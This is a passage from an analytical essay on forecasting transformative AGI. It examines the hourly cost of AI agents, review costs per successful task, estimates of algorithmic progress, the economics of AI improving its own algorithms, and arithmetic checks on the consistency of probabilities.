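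This does not refute the five- to tenfold fall. Zhu cites a later Epoch AI study by Emberson and Roodman, which found that the lowest cost of reaching each level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Zhu's data on completed tasks include only 14 of the 87 models that set those lowest costs, so Zhu cannot use them to test that result. Customers who know exactly what ability they need and keep switching to the cheapest model that has it have probably saved a great deal, while those who always buy the latest model may have seen their bills go up.

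### Ord and Epoch AI on the hourly cost of agents

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, such as reading files, writing code and running it. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI can do, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to how often the agent succeeds at tasks of different lengths. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human expert two hours, however long the agent takes.

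In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of attempting a task at its time horizon, divided by the length of that horizon. He read the costs off a METR chart showing how each agent's horizon grew as spending on tokens increased. At first, extra spending lengthened the horizon a lot, but later it added almost nothing.

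At their cheapest, the agents cost from $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to $40 an hour (OpenAI's o3), compared with $120 an hour for human software engineers. Costs were much higher near the limit of what each agent could do, reaching $13 an hour for Grok 4 and $350 for o3. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or roughly $10 and $240 per attempt. A task less than three times as long therefore cost about 25 times as much.

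Half of these attempts fail. If a customer tries again until the agent succeeds, the cost doubles, from $350 to $700 for o3 and from $13 to $26 for GPT-5.

Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially as agents took on longer tasks. If so, a forecast that extends METR's trend will give dates when agents can do long tasks only at an impractical price, and ordinary use will come later. He cautioned that the chart covered only a few models, that he had not plotted hourly cost against release date, and that METR had apparently estimated some of OpenAI's prices, which might make those models look several times too expensive.

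Epoch AI answered that the cost of reaching a given capability falls quickly after a model first reaches it. Ord's chart could not show this because it included only models that were among the best when they came out. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed about five million for the same score. Each token cost more, but the total cost still fell by a factor of about three in eight months, equivalent to a factor of about five per year.

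Epoch AI estimated that the cost of using AI for a given task falls "very roughly" five- to tenfold a year. In its example, an AI can first build a certain complicated website for $50,000. If the cost fell tenfold a year, the same website would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. Epoch AI accepted Ord's point that harder tasks often need more steps, which every customer has to pay for. It also doubted that the trend would continue indefinitely, because models below a certain size may be unable to work well as general agents, and small models that learn by imitating larger ones seem to fail more easily outside benchmarks.

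Ord and Epoch AI can both be right, because Ord describes the price of new work when a machine first does it and Epoch AI describes how that price changes afterwards. A forecast depends on how long the price of a new ability takes to fall below $25 an hour. The table shows this time at three rates of price decline, with Zhu's 40% as the slow case.

| Hourly cost when AI can first do the work | Tenfold fall a year | Fivefold fall a year | 40% fall a year |
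|---|---|---|---|
| $350 | 1.1 years | 1.6 years | 5 years |
| $25,000 | 3 years | 4.3 years | 14 years |
| $2.5 million | 5 years | 7 years | 23 years |

The first row starts from Ord's figure for o3, and the last from the upper end of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's calculation, at 2023 prices, for a machine that matches the brain. The fast rates come from about two years of data, so the lower rows extrapolate them far beyond that period.

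### When a person is the better buy

METR's time horizons aren't designed to measure value for money. METR usually lets an agent spend enough for its score to stop improving. METR (2026) describes an alternative, which is to choose a score and find the least an agent can spend to reach it. This allows a fair comparison of costs, but it gives no number for an agent that cannot reach the score at any price.

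In 2026 METR also compared agents with people by how much each extra dollar achieved, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The task was a speedrun, in which programmers compete to make a program finish faster. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of that time went on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models an already highly optimised version of the program and let each spend up to $10,000.

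For each of the six models, METR estimated an "expenditure horizon", the point at which spending more on the AI becomes a worse buy than paying a person. The horizons ranged from $0, meaning that the person was the better buy from the start, to $3,300. At $150 an hour, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of human work, so even the best model was worth using only up to the cost of about three working days of a person's time. METR stresses that its figure for people is very uncertain. Improving a program that experts have already improved 78 times is also much harder than ordinary programming. But research is often like this, with no correct answer at which to stop and a smaller return on each additional dollar.

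### What an hour of work costs

*WorkFactory* (2026) estimates the cost of one attempt by multiplying the number of fresh input, cached input and output tokens by their respective prices. Cached input is text the model has recently processed, such as the earlier steps of the same job, and developers charge less for it. The calculation leaves out attempts that ended in a technical error, although a customer might still have to pay for them.

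*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down token use and spending for agents that fix software, at the list prices of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. When the agents reasoned little, 90% of their tokens were cached input, 6.6% fresh input and 3.6% output, but output made up 54% of the bill. These shares imply that a fresh input token costs ten times as much as a cached one, and an output token fifty times as much.

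Suppose a model with the same price ratios has list prices of $0.30 per million tokens for cached input, $3 for fresh input and $15 for output, and uses five million tokens, in the same mix, on a task that takes a person an hour. The cached input costs $1.35, the fresh input $0.99 and the output $2.70, so one attempt costs about $5. The dollar prices and the token count are assumptions, and the total is proportional to each.

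Somebody also has to check the work. If the reviewer costs $60 an hour and takes ten minutes, each review costs $10. At a success rate of 25%, the model needs four attempts on average, and each needs a review. In general:

Expected cost per success = (cost of an attempt + cost of a review) ÷ success rate

| Success rate | Free automatic check | Ten-minute review | Thirty-minute review |
|---|---|---|---|
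| 99% | $5 | $15 | $35 |
| 90% | $6 | $17 | $39 |
| 75% | $7 | $20 | $47 |
| 50% | $10 | $30 | $70 |
| 25% | $20 | $60 | $140 |
| 10% | $50 | $150 | $350 |

If checking the model's work is free, the model meets the $25 limit when it succeeds at least 20% of the time. If each check takes a ten-minute review, it has to succeed at least 60% of the time. A thirty-minute review costs $30, so the model can't meet the limit at any success rate.

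A fall in token prices lowers the cost per success by a smaller proportion, because each attempt must also be reviewed. At a 50% success rate with a ten-minute review, a tenfold fall in token prices lowers the cost per success from $30 to $21. Raising the success rate to 90% at the original prices would instead lower it to $17. Spending more on each attempt can therefore save money if it raises the success rate enough. On one repair job in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, agents that worked from the original bug report succeeded 47% of the time with little reasoning and 99% with a lot. If the extra reasoning doubled the token cost of an attempt to $10, the cost per success would still fall from $32 to $20. Better instructions also raised the success rate on the same job to nearly 100%.

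The formula assumes that the reviewer catches every failure and that each new attempt has the same chance of success. Both assumptions could be wrong. A model with a 50% success rate may always succeed at half the tasks and never at the other half, in which case retrying doesn't help. If a company tries the model once on every task and then pays a person $60 to do each one it fails, the average cost is $15 + 0.5 × $60, or $45. That is less than $60 but well above $25.

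Long jobs can be much more expensive if nobody checks them along the way. Suppose each hour of an eight-hour job has an even chance of going wrong, and one mistake ruins the result. The job then succeeds once in 256 attempts. If each attempt costs $40 for tokens and $10 for a final review, each success costs $12,800, or $1,600 for each hour of human work replaced. If a reviewer checks every hour's work before the model goes on, the cost falls to $30 an hour. This works when someone can judge each part of the job separately, which is easier with a set of small programs than with a business strategy.

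### Why a price is not a cost

The list price of tokens may be more or less than the developer spends to supply them. A developer with few rivals can charge well above its costs, and one trying to win customers can charge below them while investors cover the loss. Zhu warns that prices in this market may be far from costs for these reasons. Large customers also negotiate discounts that outsiders cannot see.

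Some of the measured fall in prices may reflect competition. Anyone with suitable chips can sell access to an open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of achieving a given score in contest mathematics fell 11.7-fold a year across all good-value models but only 4.7-fold among open-weight ones. They attribute such gaps partly to shrinking profit margins. Margins can shrink only until they reach zero, so that part of the trend cannot last long.

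Developers can also make answers cheaper by spending more on training, either by training a small model for longer than usual or by having it learn from a larger model's answers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that a tenfold cut in the computation per answer takes ten to a hundred times as much computation in training. This is well worth it for a model with many users, but not for one that does a rare job. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's $25 includes a share of training costs, so the extra training offsets some of the saving at inference.

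Shortages can also push prices up while costs fall. Epoch AI warned in 2026 that demand for agents might soon outgrow the supply of computing power, making the best models more expensive while everyday users moved to smaller ones. However, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power itself grew 2.6-fold. Spending has also grown, and Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The price of tokens in any one year may therefore reflect demand and investors' patience as much as the cost of running a model.

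### Which work now costs less than $25 an hour

The condition seems to be met for short tasks that a model usually gets right and that a program or a quick glance can check. These include mathematics problems with a known answer and many small software fixes. Even the 2025 agents on Ord's chart could do some software work for a few dollars an hour, including the cost of failed attempts. That level of ability probably costs less now.

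Office work on a computer is a borderline case. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs. At that success rate, each completed task takes about 1.4 attempts on average. Whether the cost stays below $25 an hour depends mainly on how long a person needs to find the mistakes.

The condition does not seem to be met for open-ended research, where METR's agents soon became less cost-effective than people, or for long jobs that are hard to check in parts. For some work, AI does not yet perform well enough for price to matter. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. Token prices also exclude the cost of the robots that physical work needs.

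### What falling prices do to the forecast

Transformative AGI has to do *nearly all* tasks cheaply. Suppose AI can do 80% of the work for $2 an hour and the other 20% for $500 an hour. Making the 80% free would save money but bring transformative AGI no closer, because the other 20% would still cost $500 an hour. The price records mostly cover tasks like those in the cheap 80%. They start when a model first reaches a given score, so they exclude tasks that no model can do yet.

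In these records, the cost of a fixed level of AI ability has recently fallen several times faster than chips have improved. This weakens one assumption behind the 16% for cheap inference, that costs fall only as fast as chips improve. Each additional tenfold fall in cost adds ten percentage points to the 16%, so even one or two years at the recent pace would raise it substantially. However, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's range of computing needs may already allow for some of this saving, so adding all of it could count some of it twice.

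The cost step, like the learning step, depends a lot on when the algorithms arrive. If AI could first do nearly all work in 2035, at $25,000 an hour, a fivefold fall each year would bring it below $25 in 2039. If it arrived in 2041 at the same price, it would still cost about $1,000 an hour at the deadline. A forecaster who expects the algorithms early should therefore give the cost step a higher probability.

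A short delay matters more for forecasts of arrival in the next few years. A forecast that extends METR's trend to agents doing month-long projects in 2028 is about what the best agents can do with a generous budget. If the first such agents cost 14 times too much, as o3 did against the $25 limit, affordable ones would follow in 2029 or 2030 if prices fell at the fast rates in the table, or in about 2033 at the slow rate. A company could still use the expensive version where the result is worth far more than a person's wages, as it might be in AI research.

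## How algorithmic progress changes the forecast

Part of the fall in the price of AI comes from better algorithms, which also affect how soon anyone can build AGI in the first place. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Researchers usually measure it for training. If developers needed 10^25 FLOP to train a model to a certain test score in 2023 and 10^23 FLOP to reach the same score in 2025, training became 100 times as efficient in two years, or tenfold a year. In general:

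Yearly rate = (computation needed before ÷ computation needed now)^(1 ÷ years between)

Effective compute combines this progress with the growth of computing power:

Effective compute = physical computation × (yearly rate)^(years since the base year)

If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a training run of 10^26 FLOP three years after the base year has an effective compute of 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP. A developer using the base year's algorithms would need that much physical compute to train an equally good model.

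### How researchers estimate the rate

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a score, find the models that reached it with less computation than any earlier model, and draw a line through the results. This often leaves very few data points. Anson Ho gives an example in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training computation. Extrapolating from that pair alone would imply a 244-million-fold gain in a year, which is implausible.

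The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the score chosen as the target. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) found in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that the computation needed to classify photographs with 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the computation needed for 88% accuracy halved about every three weeks.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, avoided relying on a single score by fitting one formula to over 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured each model's loss, or how badly it predicts the next word. Loss falls as the number of parameters, N, and the amount of training text, D, increase:

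Loss = A / N^α + B / D^β

The data determine the constants A, B, α and β. Ho and colleagues then let N and D each grow by a fixed factor every year, as if newer models were larger and trained on more data than they really were. Since training computation is roughly 6 × N × D, multiplying the two factors gives the yearly gain in effective compute. The computation needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain a year (interval 1.8 to 6.3), which people usually round to three.

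The formula assumes that all developers had equally good algorithms at any given time. If the developers with the best algorithms also had the most computers, the formula can attribute the effect of one advantage to the other. Ho concedes that correcting for this could greatly change the estimated rate of progress, perhaps making it several times slower.

A later study, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used scores on 38 benchmarks instead of loss. No single benchmark can track progress for long, because weak models all fail it and strong models all pass it. But many models had taken several of the same tests, which allowed the team to link the tests and place 179 models on one scale of capability. They then assumed that:

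Capability = k × ln(training computation) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra computation and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since all the models in a generation shared one training recipe. The average estimate was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

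This result depends heavily on k, which is based on only four models per generation. The Llama 2 models imply a 4-fold gain a year and the Llama 3.1 models a 20-fold gain. Including the uncertainty within each generation, the range is 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold.

In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher fitted trend lines to the least training computation that models from 2023 to 2025 had needed to reach each level of an index averaging ten benchmarks. MIRI is a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Scher's median estimate was that the computation needed to reach a given level fell 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to the levels Scher trusted most was 57-fold, or about 60.

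The results for individual levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, and a commenter on the post argued that this spread showed the method was unreliable. Scher agreed that the exact number was doubtful and gave a personal estimate of 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. The two then predicted how much the computation needed for one high score would fall over the next year. Their forecasts were fairly close despite their disagreement about the method, with Scher expecting a 20-fold fall and the commenter about 13-fold.

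| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Predicting text, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark scores of the most capable models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark scores of the models with the best algorithms | 9-fold | 3 to 40 |
| Scher, 2025 | Least computation for a given score, 2023 to 2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 (personal estimate) |
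| Ho's essay for Epoch AI, 2026 | Personal estimate from all the evidence, all stages of training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

Some of the difference comes from what the studies measure. The 2024 study covers only pre-training, the first stage, when a model learns to predict text. The later studies use benchmark scores, which also reflect improvements in post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason at length. But most of their computation data cover only pre-training, so some post-training gains appear to have needed no extra computation. Developers also tune recent models to do well on benchmarks, which exaggerates progress.

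### Catching up with a known result

Most of the remaining difference is between catch-up progress and frontier progress. Catch-up progress, which Scher measured, is the fall in the computation needed to repeat what some model has already done. Frontier progress is the additional capability that developers could get from the same computation when no model has reached that capability before.

Catching up with an earlier model can be much faster because developers can use that model in training. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of a language model called BERT and took 3% as much computation to train. But distillation saves no computation the first time, because the larger model has to be trained too. The 3% excludes BERT's training, so a developer starting with neither model would need 103% of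 BERT's computation to get DistilBERT.

Ho and his coauthors therefore left the distilled models they could identify out of their 2025 estimate. Scher included distilled models because developers will usually have existing models to learn from. Each choice suits a different part of the forecast. Frontier progress is the better guide to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's algorithm step, because that step is about doing something for the first time. Their cost step can also benefit from catch-up progress, but only between the first AGI and 2043.

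Better data also raises the measured rate of algorithmic progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek's V3 came out almost six years apart, so at Ho's rate of tenfold a year, efficiency would have risen a million-fold between them. Ho doubts that changes in design can explain so much, and suspects that a large part came from better training data. Developers now filter web pages more carefully, pay specialists to write examples and use existing models to generate practice material. They spend billions of dollars on this, none of which is included in a count of FLOP.

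It is unclear how much of the gain is due to data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison in which most of the older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, although the researchers who made the comparison claimed a tenfold gain for their own dataset. Progress that depends on better data should be slower for jobs that nobody has recorded, such as much of the physical work that transformative AGI has to do.

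### Gains that need larger training runs

Extending the 2024 estimate over about a decade gives a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Ho and his coauthors warned that they had not observed a gain that large in their data. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reconstruct the gain by training small language models, removing one modern feature at a time and measuring how much more computation the model then needed. Together, the features they tested reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of ten.

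A much larger saving came from replacing the LSTM, a leading design for language models before 2017, with the transformer, which nearly all of them use today. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. In the experiments, it needed 7.9 times less computation than an LSTM to reach an easy level of performance and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the size of training runs in 2023 and estimated a 352-fold saving. A better balance between model size and training data contributed another 3.7-fold, and the remaining changes 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these savings come to about 3,400-fold, or 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023.

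On this account, much of the apparently steady flow of new algorithms was the growing benefit of two old ones as developers bought more chips. For a training run of only 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the whole period might be just 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give over ten years. If chips or electricity ran short, algorithmic progress would slow too. A forecast that multiplies separate growth rates for computing power and algorithms leaves out this connection.

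The measured rate of progress also depends on which older algorithm is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large transformers, all with the same twofold improvement in design. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. So a fast rate measured against an old design does not guarantee any further improvement on today's models.

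These findings also depend on a long extrapolation. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the runs of 2023, and a better-tuned LSTM might have done better. The findings also leave out reasoning models and most other advances since 2023. Ho finds the argument partly persuasive, but notes that AI kept improving in a recent year when training runs grew little, which better data seems to explain more easily.

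### Cheaper training and cheaper answers

The cost step is about inference, and progress in training does not always make answers cheaper. Scher compared two Alibaba models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one took about a tenth as much computation to train and scored higher, but it cost more to use because it generated many more tokens at about the same price per token.

Algorithmic progress can reduce the computation needed for training without reducing the computation needed for answers by the same factor. The formula for training computation is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters in use and D is the number of tokens of training text. The computation for each token of an answer depends only on N. If a new method lets a model learn from a hundredth of the text, training takes a hundredth of the computation, and answers take as much as before. If the method instead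 lets developers cut both the text and the parameters to a tenth, training again takes a hundredth of the computation, and each token of an answer takes a tenth.

In the 2024 study, better use of data accounted for several times as much improvement as better use of parameters, which suggests that efficiency improved less for inference than for training. Ho has since called this weak evidence because small changes to the analysis could reverse the result.

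The price study by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues gives a more direct estimate. Scher reports that they found efficiency improved about threefold a year when they looked only at open-weight models and removed the effect of cheaper chips.

### Five years of compounding

At the upper end of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's brain estimate, the cost of inference has to fall by five orders of magnitude to reach $25 an hour. On their trend for chips, hardware provides about 1.6 of these, so software has to provide the other 3.4, or 3.9 if inference can cost no more than $8 an hour.

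| Yearly gain | Orders of magnitude gained in five years | Years to gain 3.4 to 3.9 orders |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 1.6 | 11 to 12 |
| 3-fold | 2.4 | 7 to 8 |
| 6-fold | 3.9 | 4.4 to 5 |
| 10-fold | 5.0 | 3.4 to 3.9 |
| 16-fold | 6.0 | 2.8 to 3.2 |
| 60-fold | 8.9 | 1.9 to 2.2 |

The 60-fold annual rate comes from two years of catching up, when many developers adopted distillation and long reasoning for the first time, so it is a poor guide to the following five years. At that rate, software could close the gap in about two years, but over five years efficiency would multiply by 780 million. A model that now takes 10^26 FLOP to train would then take about 10^17, which a single H100 could perform in two minutes. So little computation probably could never produce such a model.

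The threefold estimate for inference is the most relevant to the cost step. If the first AGI arrived in 2038 and better software then cut its running costs threefold a year, they would be 2.4 orders of magnitude lower by 2043. Each order of magnitude adds about ten percentage points to the 16% chance of cheap inference, so the chance would rise to about 40% and the overall forecast from 0.4% to 1%. These are upper limits for that rate and date, because the 16% may already include some of this saving.

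The calculation also assumes that a working AGI exists in 2038, and nobody can measure how quickly a program improves before someone has written it.

### When AI improves its own algorithms

People have done most of the research behind these rates. If AI did more of it, better AI could find better algorithms, which would make the next AI better still. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes an extreme case in which software improvements alone keep AI progress accelerating, even during a chip shortage.

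Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when such an acceleration would sustain itself. Their condition has three parts:

Return to research × effect of AI on research × effect of algorithms on AI > 1

Suppose a discovery makes algorithms 10% more efficient. AI becomes more capable and contributes more to research, which improves the algorithms again. If the product of the three numbers is 0.6, this second improvement is 6%, the next is 3.6%, and all the improvements, including the first, eventually add up to 25%. If the product is 1.1, each improvement is larger than the last, and progress accelerates even if the company never hires another researcher or buys another chip.

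Cunningham and colleagues measured AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks in the same way as Ho's 2025 study. They calculated that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate from engineers' reports that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, which would make the product about 0.6. They call this calculation rough and think the 9% figure has been rising.

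The 15% threshold depends on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If both triple every year, the return is 1, close to the value their threshold implies. But if efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, while research effort triples, the return is ln 10 ÷ ln 3, or 2.1. The threshold then falls to about 7%, which the 9% already exceeds. If much of the measured progress came from larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher than 15%.

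### What the laboratories report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its engineers went from copying short pieces of code from chatbots to using agents that write entire files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic's AI model Claude now writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before its coding agent came out. Code per engineer has risen about eightfold since 2024, but this doesn't necessarily mean that researchers are making discoveries eight times as fast.

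Estimates of how much AI raises productivity are lower. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and a figure of roughly four times from Anthropic. Both estimates rely on people's own impressions. Cunningham and colleagues call for a randomised trial to measure how much each gain in AI capability raises researchers' productivity.

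Spending on agents has also risen. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's use of coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. This shows that researchers find the agents useful, or at least that OpenAI is willing to pay for them, but not how much the research improved.

Faster coding speeds up only the coding part of research. If a project is 40% coding and 60% waiting for experiments, coding eight times as fast shortens it by 35%, which makes the researcher about 1.5 times as productive. Experiments also need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes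 a University of Chicago team's review, which found that the largest past advances had needed a lot of computation to develop and test. Automated researchers with a fixed number of chips might therefore run out of computing power to test their ideas.

AI agents that improve algorithms might also use up the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares these agents to robots that help pick apples, and starts from the common observation that agents have so far taken only the low-hanging fruit. Some kinds of improvement also have a ceiling. If a program already uses a chip at half its maximum speed, using the chip more fully can at most double the program's speed.

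In the speedrun that METR used to compare agents with people, 82 successive improvements made training a small language model 33 times as fast, and AI agents had contributed little to this, according to The Decoder. However, Cunningham and colleagues note that in the laboratories' own tests, models now generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem. The same models often fail at complicated debugging.

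If AI did speed up research substantially, overall progress should speed up too. Ho and his coauthors tested on simulated data whether their 2025 method could detect a doubling in the pace of progress. It usually did so within two or three months, but it raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations where nothing had changed. In the real data, they found that the pace almost doubled around April 2024, several months before the rise of reasoning models. Progress after September 2024 also ran slightly ahead of the earlier trend, which they think was probably due to reasoning models. Since a new kind of model can speed up progress, a faster pace is not by itself evidence that AI is improving AI.

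### What feedback adds to the forecast

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not bring transformative AGI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that affect the rest of the economy. AI could become very good at making programs faster, a task whose results a computer can check, without getting much better at nursing or plumbing. Software also cannot replace the factories, robots and power plants in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's later steps, although a very capable AI might help people build them sooner.

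Ho thinks a software explosion is unlikely because a shortage of computation would probably prevent it. Still, he gives about a 15% chance that, once AI research is automated, software would improve by five orders of magnitude in one year. If there is a 20% chance that companies automate AI research by 2040, the chance of such an improvement is 3%. If only one in ten such improvements led to transformative AGI by 2043, this possibility would add 0.3 percentage points to the forecast, nearly as much as the original 0.4%.

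## How to check whether the probabilities fit together

A reader can test a forecast's probabilities for consistency without knowing how much computation a brain performs. Most of the tests need only arithmetic. If a forecast fails a test, at least one of its numbers must change, though the test may not show which.

### Compare the dates

The probability that AGI arrives by a deadline cannot fall as the deadline moves later. The probability that it arrives between two dates must also equal the difference between the probabilities for those dates. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2035, a 45% chance by 2040 and a 10% chance of arriving between the two. The first two numbers differ by 15 percentage points, so the three cannot all be right.

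Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a probability of 0.4% by 2043 and 41% by 2100. The order is coherent because the later date has the higher probability. But the probability rises by an average of 0.02 percentage points a year over the first twenty years and 0.7 points a year over the next 57, about 36 times as fast.

The algorithm step cannot explain the jump. The authors give it 60% by 2043 and 85% by 2100. This implies that if researchers still lack the algorithms in 2043, they have a 62.5% chance of finding them in the next 57 years, barely more than the 60% chance for the first twenty. A slower pace after 2043 makes sense, because twenty years of failure would suggest that the problem is hard. The jump has to come from cheaper inference, more chips and power, and having decades to train machines and recover from disasters. These are reasonable explanations, but estimates for 2050 and 2060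 would show how suddenly the authors expect the change to come.

### Reorder the steps

The chain rule allows any order, so for any two steps:

P(A) × P(B given A) = P(B) × P(A given B)

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 46% chance that industry builds enough chips and power plants, assuming the earlier algorithm, learning, cost and robot steps have succeeded. If industry does, they give a 70% chance that war does not derail progress, leaving aside the steps for regulation and AI-caused delay. Under these assumptions, the chance of both is 46% × 70%, or about 32%.

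Suppose a reader who accepts these numbers starts with war instead. He gives a 65% chance of avoiding a derailing war and, without such a war, a 60% chance of enough chips and power. That makes the chance of both 39%, which contradicts the numbers he already accepted.

He could make the numbers consistent by keeping the 46%, 65% and 60% and raising the chance of avoiding a derailing war, given enough chips, from 70% to 85%. He would then have to believe that industry builds enough chips in 20% of the futures with a derailing war. That seems plausible, since such a war would probably hit the factories.

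### Look for a sure loss

A forecaster who breaks the rules of probability, and is willing to bet at his own odds, can lose money whatever happens. Suppose he gives a 60% chance that researchers find the algorithms by 2040 and a 50% chance that, if they do, machine labour is cheap by then. Asked directly about both, he says 20%, although his other answers imply 30%. A bookmaker offers him three bets that he should consider fair:

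- He pays 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if both events happen and nothing if only the algorithms arrive. If the algorithms do not arrive, he gets his 50 cents back.
- He sells the bookmaker, for 20 cents, a ticket worth $1 if both events happen.
- He sells the bookmaker, for another 20 cents, a ticket worth 50 cents if the algorithms do not arrive.

The bookmaker collects 50 cents and spends 40. The later payments always cancel out:

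| What happens by 2040 | Bookmaker pays | Forecaster pays | Bookmaker's overall profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms and cheap labour | $1 | $1 | 10 cents |
| Algorithms only | Nothing | Nothing | 10 cents |
| No algorithms | 50 cents | 50 cents | 10 cents |

Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Few people bet on AGI at their published odds, but the possibility of a sure loss shows the multiplication rule is more than a convention.

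Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, proved a similar result about accuracy. For every incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set scores better in every possible outcome. The score is the sum of the squared differences between each probability and what happened, counting 1 for an event that occurs and 0 for one that doesn't, so lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AGI arrives by 2040 and a 70% chance that it does not. If it arrives, he scores 0.6² + 0.7², or 0.85. If it doesn't, he scores 0.4² + 0.3², or 0.25. If he had said 35% and 65%, he would have scored 0.845 or 0.245, which is better either way.

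A coherent forecast can still score worse than an incoherent one. If AGI arrived by 2040, a coherent forecaster who gave 1% and 99% would score 1.96, much worse than the forecaster who gave 40% and 70%.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use the sure loss to measure how inconsistent a forecaster is. They imagine a market that rewards traders according to the logarithm of the probability, and calculate the largest profit a trader could guarantee by correcting the forecaster's numbers. If p is the probability of an event and q the probability of its opposite, then:

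Guaranteed profit = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

For 50% and 60%, the profit is about 0.01, which they treat as the threshold for failing the test. A mismatch of a few percentage points matters more when the probabilities are extreme. If p and q add up to 95%, the profit is about 0.0025 when p is 50%, which is well below the threshold, but 0.03 when p is 0.4%, which is well above it.

### Ask how far the steps move together

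Correlation measures how strongly two events tend to happen together, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always coincide. For two events with probabilities a and b and correlation r:

P(both) = ab + r × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

If two events each have a 50% chance and their correlation is 0.6, they happen together 40% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent. Out of 100 futures, both happen in 40, neither in 40, and just one of them in 20. So if one happens, the other has an 80% chance.

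Critics of the essay noticed that several of its steps seem likely to happen or fail together. For example, cheap inference and a huge expansion of chip production both depend on better chips, and better AI would attract money for both. Sanders agreed that the steps were "massively correlated", but replied that the estimates already allowed for this. The two authors would have given the expansion of chip production a probability far below 46% if they had not assumed that the earlier steps had happened.

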